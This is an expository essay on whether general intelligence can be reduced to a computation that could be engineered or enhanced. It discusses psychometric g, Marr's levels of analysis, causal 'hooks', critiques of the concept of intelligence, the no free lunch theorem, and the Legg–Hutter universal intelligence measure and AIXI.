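# Can general intelligence be reduced to a computation that could be engineered or enhanced?

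## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Overall intelligence, which most authors call general intelligence, is ability across many kinds of mental task. Psychologists have measured it with batteries of tests for more than a century, and other researchers have tried to build it since the middle of the twentieth century. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the effort to build it to the founders of cognitive science, who were inspired by the first digital computers and tried to understand the mind as a system that represents and transforms information. If they were right, intelligence might be a computation that a person could write down, run on a machine and improve.

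People still dispute whether general intelligence can be reduced to a computation that could be engineered or enhanced. Some critics hold that the word "intelligence" is only a placeholder for an explanation. Others grant that the word means something but think it covers too many separate abilities for anyone to find a single place to improve them. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, not by the material that plays the role. Defenders of the computational theory of mind hold that thinking is computation over internal states that carry information. Both groups reply to the critics that an engineer could in principle build a mind and change it.

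Much of the disagreement turns on what people mean by "intelligence", by "computation" and by "improve".

### Three things that "intelligence" names

Suppose a school gives its pupils twenty tests, from vocabulary to mental arithmetic. Each pupil has an average over the twenty, and people often call that average the pupil's intelligence. Any pupil or machine has such an average, however it works. The average depends on which tasks the examiner chooses, and it can hide how ability varies across them. A program that scores 100 at chess and zero on nine other tasks has an average of 10, and so does a program that scores 10 on all ten. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, argues that any single figure for the overall intelligence of Google Maps or IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would obscure important skills and deficits.

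Pupils who do well on one test also tend to do well on the others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. A statistician can summarise these correlations in a single variable, the g factor. The g factor describes a group of people and a set of tests, so nobody could compute it from one pupil's answers alone.

People also use "intelligence" for the mechanism, meaning whatever in the pupils' heads produces the answers.

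In *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023) distinguish the composite score of an IQ test, "psychometric g" (the statistical factor) and "theoretical g" (the mechanism or mechanisms in the brain that produce the factor). They complain that researchers commonly conflate the factor with the mechanism. On the theories they favour, they compare the factor to a car engine's horsepower. Horsepower is a useful figure, but it results from fuel, ignition, cooling and other systems working together and is not itself a part of the engine.

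In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) warn that a general factor in test scores does not imply a single organ of general intelligence in the brain. They give the example of a set of mediocre thermometers read in many places. A factor computed from the readings would represent temperature, which is physically real and causes every reading. But a factor may instead be like an economic index, which summarises the state of an economy and causes none of the results that go into it. Researchers who find a factor still have to work out which of the two it resembles.

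They also separate the question of how people do a task from the question of why some people do it better. Somebody could explain perfectly how humans solve arithmetic problems and have no idea why some humans are better at it. Somebody could also know that practice accounts for much of the difference between chess players and still know little about how anyone plays chess. A mechanism that everyone had in equal measure would therefore not show up in the g factor, even if nobody could answer a single question without it.

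In practice, researchers move between these senses. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, researchers measure general intelligence with a factor from a varied battery of tests, a total score on one mixed test, or a score on a single narrower test that correlates strongly with the factor. The choice may not matter much for ranking people. But an engineer can raise an average or a factor score only by changing something that produces the performance.

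### What a computational description is

The usual account of what it takes to describe a system as a computation comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who used a supermarket cash register to explain it in his book *Vision* (1982).

The most abstract level of description, which Marr called the computational theory, covers what the cash register does and why. The register does addition, and Marr derived this from rules that shoppers already accept: buying nothing costs nothing; neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two separate piles changes the total; and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. He argued that these rules define addition and hold however the machine represents its numbers.

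The next level is the procedure, which needs a way of writing numbers and a set of steps. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. To add 5 to 37 in Arabic numerals, a person adds the right-hand digits to get 12, writes down 2, and carries 1 to the 3, which gives 42. Carrying also works in binary, where 100101 plus 101 is 101010, or forty-two. Roman numerals can express the same sum, but carrying does not work on them, and Marr remarked that multiplying them is especially hard.

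Systems made of different materials, such as a child with a pencil and the transistors in a cash register, may follow the same steps. Marr's more striking example was a machine that two engineers built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children, which ran a standard procedure for never losing at tic-tac-toe.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, so knowing one leaves much open about the others. The division into three is not fixed, and Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had distinguished four levels, with the mechanism separate from the hardware.

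The developers of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, know much more about it at some levels than at others. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that developers know the model's training objective exactly, because they chose it. The model must predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. The developers also have a full record of the material, in the form of billions of connection weights, but they do not know the procedure that the weights carry out. The objective alone still supports predictions. A system that learned by predicting text should do better when the right answer is a common string than when it is a rare one, and Ku and colleagues report a test of this on GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. When counting the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time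 if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, a number that people write less often.

"Intelligence is a computation" can be a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that some program would do everything a mind does, though its text might be as long as a complete list of the brain's connections. The strong claim is that a mind has a compact description, one much shorter than a list of everything it does or contains. Addition has a compact description, since a page of rules covers infinitely many sums.

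A description can also be compact but useless in practice. A program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game and choosing the best move. That method fits in a sentence, but no computer could finish running it. A computation is tractable if the time and memory it needs stay feasible as the problem grows.

The question here is about intellectual abilities, not consciousness. Someone could believe that only a living body has feelings and still accept that a machine might add, plan and prove theorems as well as any person. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, finds Marr's account of the material too coarse for that purpose and divides it into three further levels: the intrinsic causal structure of a system, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's coupling with its environment.

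### What would count as a hook

A complete description of a system may not show an engineer how to improve it. For that, the engineer needs a hook, which is a single variable that someone can change from outside to raise performance on many unrelated tasks without working on each one separately.

The clock in an ordinary computer is a hook. It sets the pace at which the processor carries out instructions, so a faster clock speeds up every program on the machine, including programs written independently of each other. A spell-checker is not a hook, because improving it leaves the chess and payroll programs unchanged. The clock is a hook only for speed, though. A program with a mistaken spelling rule will still make the same mistake on a faster clock.

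The idea rests on the interventionist account of causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys. On this account causes are handles: if C causes E, then changing C in the right way changes E. Most of the work goes into saying what the right way is. A falling barometer goes with storms, because low air pressure produces both, but nobody brings on a storm by pushing the needle down. A patient may recover after swallowing a drug that does nothing, because the act of treatment had a placebo effect. To exclude such cases, the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock put four conditions on an intervention on X that is meant to test whether X causes Y:

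- it alone sets the value of X, overriding whatever normally does so;
- it does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X;
- it does not itself come from something that affects Y by such a route;
- it leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from X to Y.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to the value x, rather than observing that X has that value. A storm is likely given a low barometer reading, but the probability of a storm given do(low reading) is the ordinary probability of a storm.

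The definition of a hook carries over directly. Let Y₁, Y₂, …, Yₙ be performance on n unrelated tasks, and let B stand for the background circumstances. Moving X from x to x′ changes performance on task i by

Yᵢ(do x′, B) − Yᵢ(do x, B),

or by the difference between the two averages where chance plays a part. X is a hook if the change is an improvement for many of the tasks at once.

A variable that merely predicts performance everywhere may fail this test, as the barometer does. Coaching pupils on the questions of an IQ test fails as the placebo does, because it raises their scores without raising the ability. The effect of an intervention also depends on the background B. A nutrient might raise performance in a child who lacks it and do nothing for a well-fed one. A hook must also be a cause that someone can change. The interventionist account can treat the moon's gravity as a cause of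 the tides, but nobody can move the moon. Similarly, a feature of the brain might affect every mental task and still be impossible for anyone to change.

It matters whether intelligence is a single variable because some arguments assume that it is. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum essay, attributes such an argument to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that surpass humans. According to the essay, Bostrom first takes intelligence to be the ability to do most human mental tasks, including designing AI systems. He then treats it as a single quantity that grows faster the more of it a machine already has. The essay objects that if intelligence is a collection of distinct abilities, there may be no single variable to put into the growth equation. One reader replied that an AI system could improve several variables at once, and that a few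 features of the mind might account for nearly all of human reasoning. This reply is fair, because a few variables would be almost as useful to an engineer as one, whereas making ten thousand small improvements, each good for one task, would be ordinary piecemeal work.

### The five claims

Anyone who proposes to write intelligence down and then build it or raise it directly relies on five claims.

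1. **A usable definition.** People can tell whether a system has more or less intelligence than before. A statement by the American Psychological Association from 1995, which *Intelligence as a Developing Function* quotes, lists abilities such as understanding complex ideas and learning from experience, and adds that a person's performance varies with the occasion, the domain and the criteria of the judge. For machines the difficulty is greater, since, as AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes, no general measure is meaningful across all possible minds.
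2. **A common cause.** Something in the mechanism contributes to performance on many different tasks, so that success across them does not come from a separate source for each.
3. **A computational description.** Somebody could state what an intelligent system computes and by which procedure, preferably in compact form.
4. **A feasible computation.** The procedure is tractable on hardware that people could build.
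5. **A hook.** There is a variable to change.

Some of these claims depend on others. Nobody could recognise success without a definition, and a computation must exist before anyone can ask whether it is feasible. A common cause, however, is not always a hook, meaning something we could change to improve intelligence. McGrew and colleagues observe that the arrows in standard factor analysis diagrams run from g to the tests, which suggests that anyone who wants to improve intellectual functioning must change g. That follows only if g is a cause and can be changed. There can also be a hook that is not a common cause of differences. If every computer in an office runs at the same clock speed, the clock explains none of the differences between the machines, but a faster clock would speed up all of them.

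A mind could also be wholly computational and have no hook. It could be like a drawer that holds a pocket calculator, a chess computer, an electronic dictionary and a thousand other devices, each with its own chip and battery. Every device computes, and an engineer with the circuit diagrams could copy the whole drawer, but no single change would improve all the devices. For AI, one imagined hook is a big innovation in software architecture that improves a whole system. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a description of that scenario by the economist Robin Hanson, one of its critics. Hanson can reject the scenario without denying that minds are computations.

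A hook also doesn't require a theory of the computation. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, lists nutrition among the interventions that already offer modest gains in intelligence. If a nutrient does have that effect across many tasks, it is a hook, and a doctor could use it without knowing what the brain computes or whether it computes at all. But this would not bring the doctor any closer to building an intelligent machine, which requires a computational description that is feasible to carry out.

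## The argument that "general intelligence" is an undefined placeholder

Anyone who wants to engineer intelligence directly needs a usable definition of it, and some critics doubt that there is one. They make four complaints: that the word "intelligence" explains nothing, that it has no technical meaning, that people change its meaning mid-argument, and that it puts many separate abilities on one scale. Answering one complaint may not answer the others.

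### Whether the word explains anything

Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, argues that it is circular to explain problem-solving by intelligence. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do many kinds of task.) People watch an agent solve problems, infer that it has a capacity called intelligence, and then use that capacity to explain why it solves problems. A student doctor in Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* makes the same mistake when he says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means a power to cause sleep.

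*The Futility of Intelligence*, by LessWrong contributor XiXiDu, tests whether the word "intelligence" adds anything to a prediction. Its example is the prediction that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology. The prediction is just as informative when shortened to "an AI will invent nanotechnology", and it fits exactly the same outcomes when "magic" replaces "intelligence". XiXiDu accepts the statement that a machine sorts a list by quicksort, because quicksort is a specific procedure that a reader can examine.

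One commenter replied that "fast" is no better than "intelligent" by this standard, yet "fast" does explain things. Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out other explanations, such as a head start or rivals who weren't trying. Likewise, saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent rules out luck, greater numbers and better weapons.

This reply needs a way to recognise intelligence other than by victories. Another commenter pointed out that an observer can count troops before a battle, whereas tactical ability shows mainly in who wins. A general has a one in sixteen chance of winning four even battles by luck, and he may then mistake his luck for genius. One remedy proposed in the discussion is to look at the general's chess, his grades at military school and what other officers think of his tactics. If these predict who wins, the explanation is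 no longer circular, because calling a general "intelligent" then links his performance on one task to his performance on another.

The commenters disagreed about how much different skills have in common. One suspected that generalship and chess share little. The other replied that a dog would be terrible at both, as well as at mathematics and cooking, and that humans can hardly have evolved a separate part of the brain for submarine tactics.

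So the word can explain why one agent succeeds where another fails, but it is much less useful to an engineer. Saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" attributes the sleep to the opium rather than to the dark bedroom, but it doesn't help a chemist make a stronger drug. The sceptical commenter made a similar point about "being smarter", which may just summarise many details that somebody got right. An engineer would still have to work out those details.

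### Whether the word has a technical meaning

*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 Pebblebed essay by a computer scientist who helped start FAIR, Facebook's AI laboratory, makes a different complaint. It argues that no concept in mathematics, information theory or computer science corresponds to "intelligence", so researchers cannot prove theorems about it, calculate its limits or test whether a system has it. The word's meaning also keeps changing, because people tend to stop calling a mental process intelligence once somebody understands it well enough to systematise it. Compilers, which translate programming languages into machine instructions, once counted as AI.

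The essay recommends the concept of hardness instead. Roughly, a problem is hard if there are strong theoretical reasons to doubt that anyone could solve it efficiently. One example is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Another is choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold, given each item's weight and value. Hardness is a property of the problem, so it limits every solver, regardless of how intelligent the solver is.

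For the same reason, hardness cannot replace intelligence. It sets limits that all solvers share, but it does not explain why one solver does better than another within those limits, as a grandmaster does better than a novice when given the same chess positions.

The claim that no formal concept exists is also too strong. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a mathematical measure of an agent's success across all computable environments. But experts have not agreed on a definition. XiXiDu quotes the psychologist Robert Sternberg's remark that there seem to be almost as many definitions as experts asked. The lack of an agreed definition rules out proofs, but the word is still useful. Readers understand the Pebblebed essay's own description of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as a lot smarter than almost everyone else.

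### Whether the meaning stays fixed

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a forum essay, accuses Bostrom of moving between two senses of "intelligence", the ability to do most human mental tasks and a single quantity that can grow. It also finds a third sense in his book, which is skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends.

According to the essay, Bostrom needs the broad sense of intelligence, ability at most human tasks, when he argues that a superintelligent machine would acquire "superpowers" such as hacking, strategy and social manipulation, because a good planner might still be poor at language or at handling people. He needs the planning sense for his orthogonality thesis, which holds that a machine's level of intelligence is separate from its final goals, so a brilliant machine might have no goal except making paperclips. The essay argues that this is plausible for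 a mere planner but very unlikely for a machine that could do everything else people do, including pondering moral dilemmas and asking what makes a life good.

The essay rates how plausible each of Bostrom's conclusions is under each sense of "intelligence", and describes these ratings as vague and subjective. It rates a rapid takeoff as likely only if intelligence is a single quantity, the full set of superpowers only if intelligence covers all human tasks, and absurd goals only if intelligence is planning skill.

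An argument fails if a word changes meaning partway through, and the remedy is to keep to one sense. If Bostrom kept to the broad sense throughout, he could still conclude that a machine able to do what people do would predict and plan, because people do both. Readers could still disagree about whether a machine that was good at moral reflection would give up an absurd goal, but they would be disagreeing about how minds work, not what a word means. One reader of the essay doubted that it would, because gifted and famous intellectuals have made dangerous moral errors. The argument about rapid growth is harder to repair because it needs one or more quantities that can grow.

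### Whether many abilities fit on one scale

In an essay quoted in The New Atlantis, the technology writer Kevin Kelly considers ranking eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, by intelligence. He sees no scientific evidence that such a ranking exists and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. The New Atlantis adds that dogs can read people's tone of voice and posture in ways that chimpanzees cannot, but cannot use tools as crows do.

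The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the case more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are a great many goals and environments, and there is no neutral way to sort and weigh them. They say one model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56 while an equally plausible model gives a very different figure.

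Test scores don't determine how much each skill should count. For example, program A might score 90 on language and 20 on navigation, while program B scores 50 and 70. B leads by 60 to 55 if the two skills count equally, but A leads by 72.5 to 55 if language counts three times as much as navigation.

But a program that scored 95 and 75 would beat both A and B under any weights. Kelly's conclusion therefore goes too far, because a machine that was better than people at every mental task would be smarter than humans on any scale built from those tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept such comparisons where they are clear, and agree that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

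Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will often allow such clear comparisons. They expect "strange intelligence", which is far better than people at some things, worse at others, and prone to errors that few people would make. For instance, researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Critics take this as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions fool people, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. They give equally little weight to a language model's good performance on an IQ test, because one kind of test does not establish a broad range of abilities in a machine.

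If they are right, we must choose weights to say whether a mix of gains and losses has made a system more intelligent overall. A hook improves performance on many tasks at once, so it does not depend on the weights in this way. The lack of a single scale therefore does not show that there is no hook.

### The no free lunch theorem

Mathematics also limits how general any intelligence could be. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) cite David Wolpert and William Macready's no free lunch theorem. Under this theorem, no single learning algorithm or optimisation strategy works best for every problem. For learning, this means that if all possible problems count equally, every rule for guessing has the same average success on cases it has not seen.

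The smallest interesting case has three points, A, B and C, and the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 functions that assign yes or no to each point. A learner sees the values at A and B and has to guess the value at C. The table shows the results of two opposite guessing rules on all eight functions.

| A | B | C | Guess the same as B | Guess the opposite of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
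| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each rule is right for four of the eight functions, and no other rule can do better or worse. Whatever the learner sees at A and B, exactly two functions fit, and they differ only at C. The learner has the same information in both cases, so it makes the same guess, which is right for one function and wrong for the other. Guessing at random does not help, because a rule that guesses yes with probability p is right with probability p for one function and 1 − p for the other, which averages one half. The proof also works for a million points, because half of the functions that fit the known values have a yes at any given hidden point.

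All of this depends on counting the eight functions equally. Suppose A, B and C are three days in a row, yes means rain, and the weather changes at most once in three days. Yes-no-yes and no-yes-no are then impossible. Guessing the same as B is right for four of the remaining six functions, and guessing the opposite is right for only two.

With many points, almost every possible function is as patternless as a record of coin tosses. Fewer than one in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the full list of its values, because there are far fewer short descriptions than functions. The theorem gives these patternless functions nearly all the weight, but they are not the problems people want to solve. Weather, grammar and the movement of objects all have structure, and some of it recurs across fields. For example, things tend to stay as they were, and similar causes tend to have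 similar effects. A learner that relied on such regularities could do well on many unrelated tasks.

The theorem therefore rules out superior ability over all possible problems, but not over the problems that occur in the world. Whether superior ability is possible there depends largely on how much structure those problems share, which people can learn only by studying them.

Goldfeder and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that generality is intractable in practice. They argue that a system with finite resources does better by concentrating on fewer tasks, and give the example of AlphaFold, a program built to predict protein structures. They also cite "negative transfer", in which training on several tasks together makes performance worse, but they acknowledge that tasks with a shared structure can help each other. The theorem does not determine how often joint training helps and how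 often it harms, so this has to be tested by experiment.

### Whether human intelligence is general

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was leaving Meta, argued publicly about general intelligence with Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said people use the term for human-level intelligence, but humans are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search enough lines of play.

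In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with Manyika (2026), LeCun calls human intelligence "not general at all" but has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He describes part of the disagreement about AGI as a question of vocabulary.

Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from, because of the no free lunch theorem. But he held that a general system's architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He had in mind a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation a real computer can, and he described brains and large AI models as approximations of one. He also found it amazing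 that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

Hassabis is right to separate "general" from "universal". Someone who can learn law, carpentry and Portuguese has general ability in the ordinary sense, although nobody could learn everything. The chess example shows that machines outperform people at one task, which is little evidence of how many tasks people can learn.

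His appeal to Turing machines is weaker. A laptop is also an approximate Turing machine. It can run any program that fits in its memory, but it cannot work out which program a new task requires, and nobody would call it intelligent just because it can run many programs. The condition "given enough data" also weakens his argument considerably. In the example with three points, a learner that sees all three values can avoid mistakes just by storing them, without generalizing at all.

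Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, answer Hassabis differently. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, and they add that people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. The second point is true, but it is equally true of a thermostat. Since the fraction is almost zero for both a physicist and a thermostat, it cannot show that the physicist lacks general intelligence.

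Hassabis defines AGI without using Turing machines. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him at Davos in January 2026 describing a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including the creativity of Einstein or Mozart and an athlete's control of the body. A Chinese news report by 程 (2026), *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, adds that in February he proposed testing whether an AI given only the scientific knowledge from before 1901 can derive what Einstein published in 1905, such as special relativity.

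Almost no human could pass that test. It makes sense only as a test of what human brains have achieved collectively, and at Davos Hassabis did refer to what the smartest people had done with their brain architectures. So he uses "general" to mean covering the whole human range. This meaning is definite, and close to the one LeCun says people give the term, but it does not imply that a single mechanism produces the range.

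### Replacing "general" with "adaptable"

Goldfeder and colleagues would drop AGI as a goal. They say a definition must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and they find that well-known definitions each fail at least one of these requirements. They consider Legg and Hutter's measure infeasible because no finite system could do well in so many environments. They reject as inconsistent a definition by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and others, which asks a machine to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, because they think adults are not general. They call OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, impossible to assess because the list of tasks to test would keep growing.

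They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans cannot do. The measure is how quickly the system learns new tasks, so an examiner would not need a complete list of skills or a system that already has them all.

The proposal is also incomplete, because Goldfeder and colleagues use the word "useful" to exclude an infinity of pointless tasks but leave others to define usefulness. Learning speed raises the problem of weights again, since a system might learn languages quickly and carpentry slowly. Their complaint about Hendrycks's definition, which is based on matching a well-educated adult, is mostly about the label. That target is defined whether or not anyone calls it general, although a bad label may, as they reply, lead a whole field to imitate people when it could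 aim for more.

Goldfeder and colleagues' slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. But something still has to adapt a system to each task. If one learning process produced both specialists, improving that process would improve both, so it would be a good place to look for a computation to engineer or enhance. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that any single system could adapt as humans do, and they favour a hierarchy of different models.

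### Useful words without a known mechanism

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks critics demand more of "intelligence" than of other words. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) describes concepts as bundles of useful correlations. When Alexander calls the boxer Mike Tyson stronger than his own grandmother, he means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and gripping. People say "stronger" to save time, because these abilities usually go together. If Tyson is the better boxer but Arnold Schwarzenegger lifts more, there may be no answer to which of them is stronger.

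Alexander also argues that people would have no reason to talk about strength if arm strength did not correlate with grip strength and neither correlated with winning fights. He thinks intelligence passes the equivalent test, and compares the 0.72 correlation between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, with the 0.76 correlation between the grip strengths of a person's two hands. But the SAT figure covers only two school subjects and does not show why the scores correlate.

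This is a good answer to the complaints about technical meaning and the single scale, because a fuzzy concept like "strength" can support some comparisons and not others. The example is also useful to an engineer because it shows that a single intervention can increase a whole bundle of abilities. Strength is only a bundle, but Alexander notes that steroids make all the muscles grow. Other bundles of correlated abilities may or may not have such an intervention.

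A correlation found within a population may not hold outside it. People who are good at arithmetic tend to be good at reading, but a pocket calculator can only do arithmetic. Alexander's best examples from AI come from one family of systems. GPT-4 beats GPT-2 at both halves of the SAT, and he argues that OpenAI succeeded because it enlarged its networks and their training data instead of designing each ability by hand. If so, the vague idea of intelligence helped engineers choose a useful approach. But they changed the size of the network and the amount of data, and they could have described both without using the word "intelligence".

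Scientists have also made productive use of words long before anyone knew the mechanism behind them. Experimenters had thermometers in the seventeenth century, about two hundred years before physicists explained temperature by the motion of molecules. LeCun, in his conversation with Manyika, mentions the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T of a gas, with R a constant. The law predicts that the pressure of gas in a sealed, rigid container will double if its absolute temperature doubles, and using it doesn't require knowing where any molecule is. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909. Within four years Alfred Sturtevant had mapped the order of several genes on a fruit fly chromosome by counting how often offspring inherited traits separately, forty years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

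XiXiDu compares intelligence to phlogiston, a placeholder that failed. Chemists once believed that burning things gave it off. Temperature did better, for reasons that people could check. Mercury, alcohol and gas thermometers agree closely, and physicists can correct the differences. Temperature also appears in laws with quantities that people measure separately, and it applies to iron and water as well as to air. People can also raise it by heating something and see what else changes.

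"Intelligence" would be unlike temperature if equally sensible sets of tests ranked the same systems in different orders and nothing could show which order was right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this for AI. It would also be unlike temperature if scores on different tests correlated among people but not among machines, or if a score predicted nothing beyond the tests that produced it. The worst discovery for an engineer would be that every change that improved performance on one kind of task had no effect on any other kind.

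Even a useful term may not name a single quantity. A fruit fly has roughly one temperature, so anyone can raise it by warming the fly's jar. But the fly has more than ten thousand genes, and a biologist who wants to change it genetically has to find out which ones to alter.

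## Attempts to define intelligence mathematically

One way to answer the complaint that "intelligence" has no technical meaning is to define it with a formula. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists now at Google DeepMind, did this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started from an informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed each part mathematically.

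### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter describe every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. In each round, the environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and wins a dollar for each right guess. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, a player who keeps guessing one head is right only 18% of the time, while a player who counts the results and switches to two heads is then right 81% of the time. So an agent that learns can do well in more environments than one with a fixed habit.

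The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The terms are as follows.

- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- E is the set of all computable environments that meet this condition. An environment is computable if a program can work out the probability of each observation and reward, so it may still involve chance.
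- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it with a loop. Most long random strings have no description much shorter than themselves.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs a program 10 bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much.

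Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. The no free lunch theorem counts all problems equally, so it does not apply to their measure. They give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the right answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter take this as evidence that preferring the simpler rule is part of what people mean by intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

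The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it earns a high reward in only one environment, and the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe. A program that keeps a table of which actions earned rewards after which observations scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. It scores higher still if its table includes its last two actions, since it can then learn, for example, to alternate between two buttons.

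Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because nobody can calculate K in general. Legg and Hutter say they are offering a definition, not a test. They suggest estimating the score by generating random programs to serve as environments, running the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. The older C-Test avoids the problem of calculating K by using a measure of complexity that also accounts for running time. Its questions include which letter comes after a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and people who took it got reasonable results.

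### AIXI

Hutter had already defined the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. In each round AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far. It starts with the weights 2^(−K) and revises them by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities in the light of evidence. It then works out what rewards each possible plan would bring in each of these environments, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total. If AIXI looks m rounds beyond the current round t, its action is

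aₜ = argmax Σ … max Σ [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ 2^(−K(ρ)) ρ(x₁…xₜ₊ₘ | a₁…aₜ₊ₘ).

Here a stands for actions, r for rewards and x for what the environment sends back. The last sum runs over the possible environments ρ. Each "max" picks the best action for a round, and each of the other sums averages over what the environment might send back. AIXI tries something new whenever the expected later reward from the information is high enough, so it needs no separate rule for when to experiment.

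AIXI is the best agent only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, notes that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. For example, a program written for chess could beat AIXI at chess while AIXI was still learning the rules.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, someone would have to run every shorter program to rule it out. Some would finish with the wrong output, but others might still be running after a year, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. Even if K were known, planning would take too much computation. With 4 possible actions and 10 possible replies in each round, the next 20 rounds could go in 40²⁰ ways, or about 10³².

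Researchers have built simplified versions of AIXI. One of them, Hutter's AIXItl, runs every program up to length l for up to time t in each round, then picks the output with the best provable guarantee of reward. AIXItl is computable, but each bit added to l doubles the number of programs to run.

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes a version of AIXI that ran on a workstation. It considers only environments in which what happens next depends on the recent past (at most the last 96 bits of history in the experiments), rather than all computable environments. It also samples possible futures, typically 500 per decision during learning, rather than examining all of them. The researchers tested it on eight small games without giving it the rules. The games included a maze with cheese in it, tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, and poker with a three-card deck. The program matched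 or beat two other learning programs on every game, and with enough practice and search it came close to the best possible play. But reaching that level took about 500,000 rounds of experience at tic-tac-toe and five million at poker.

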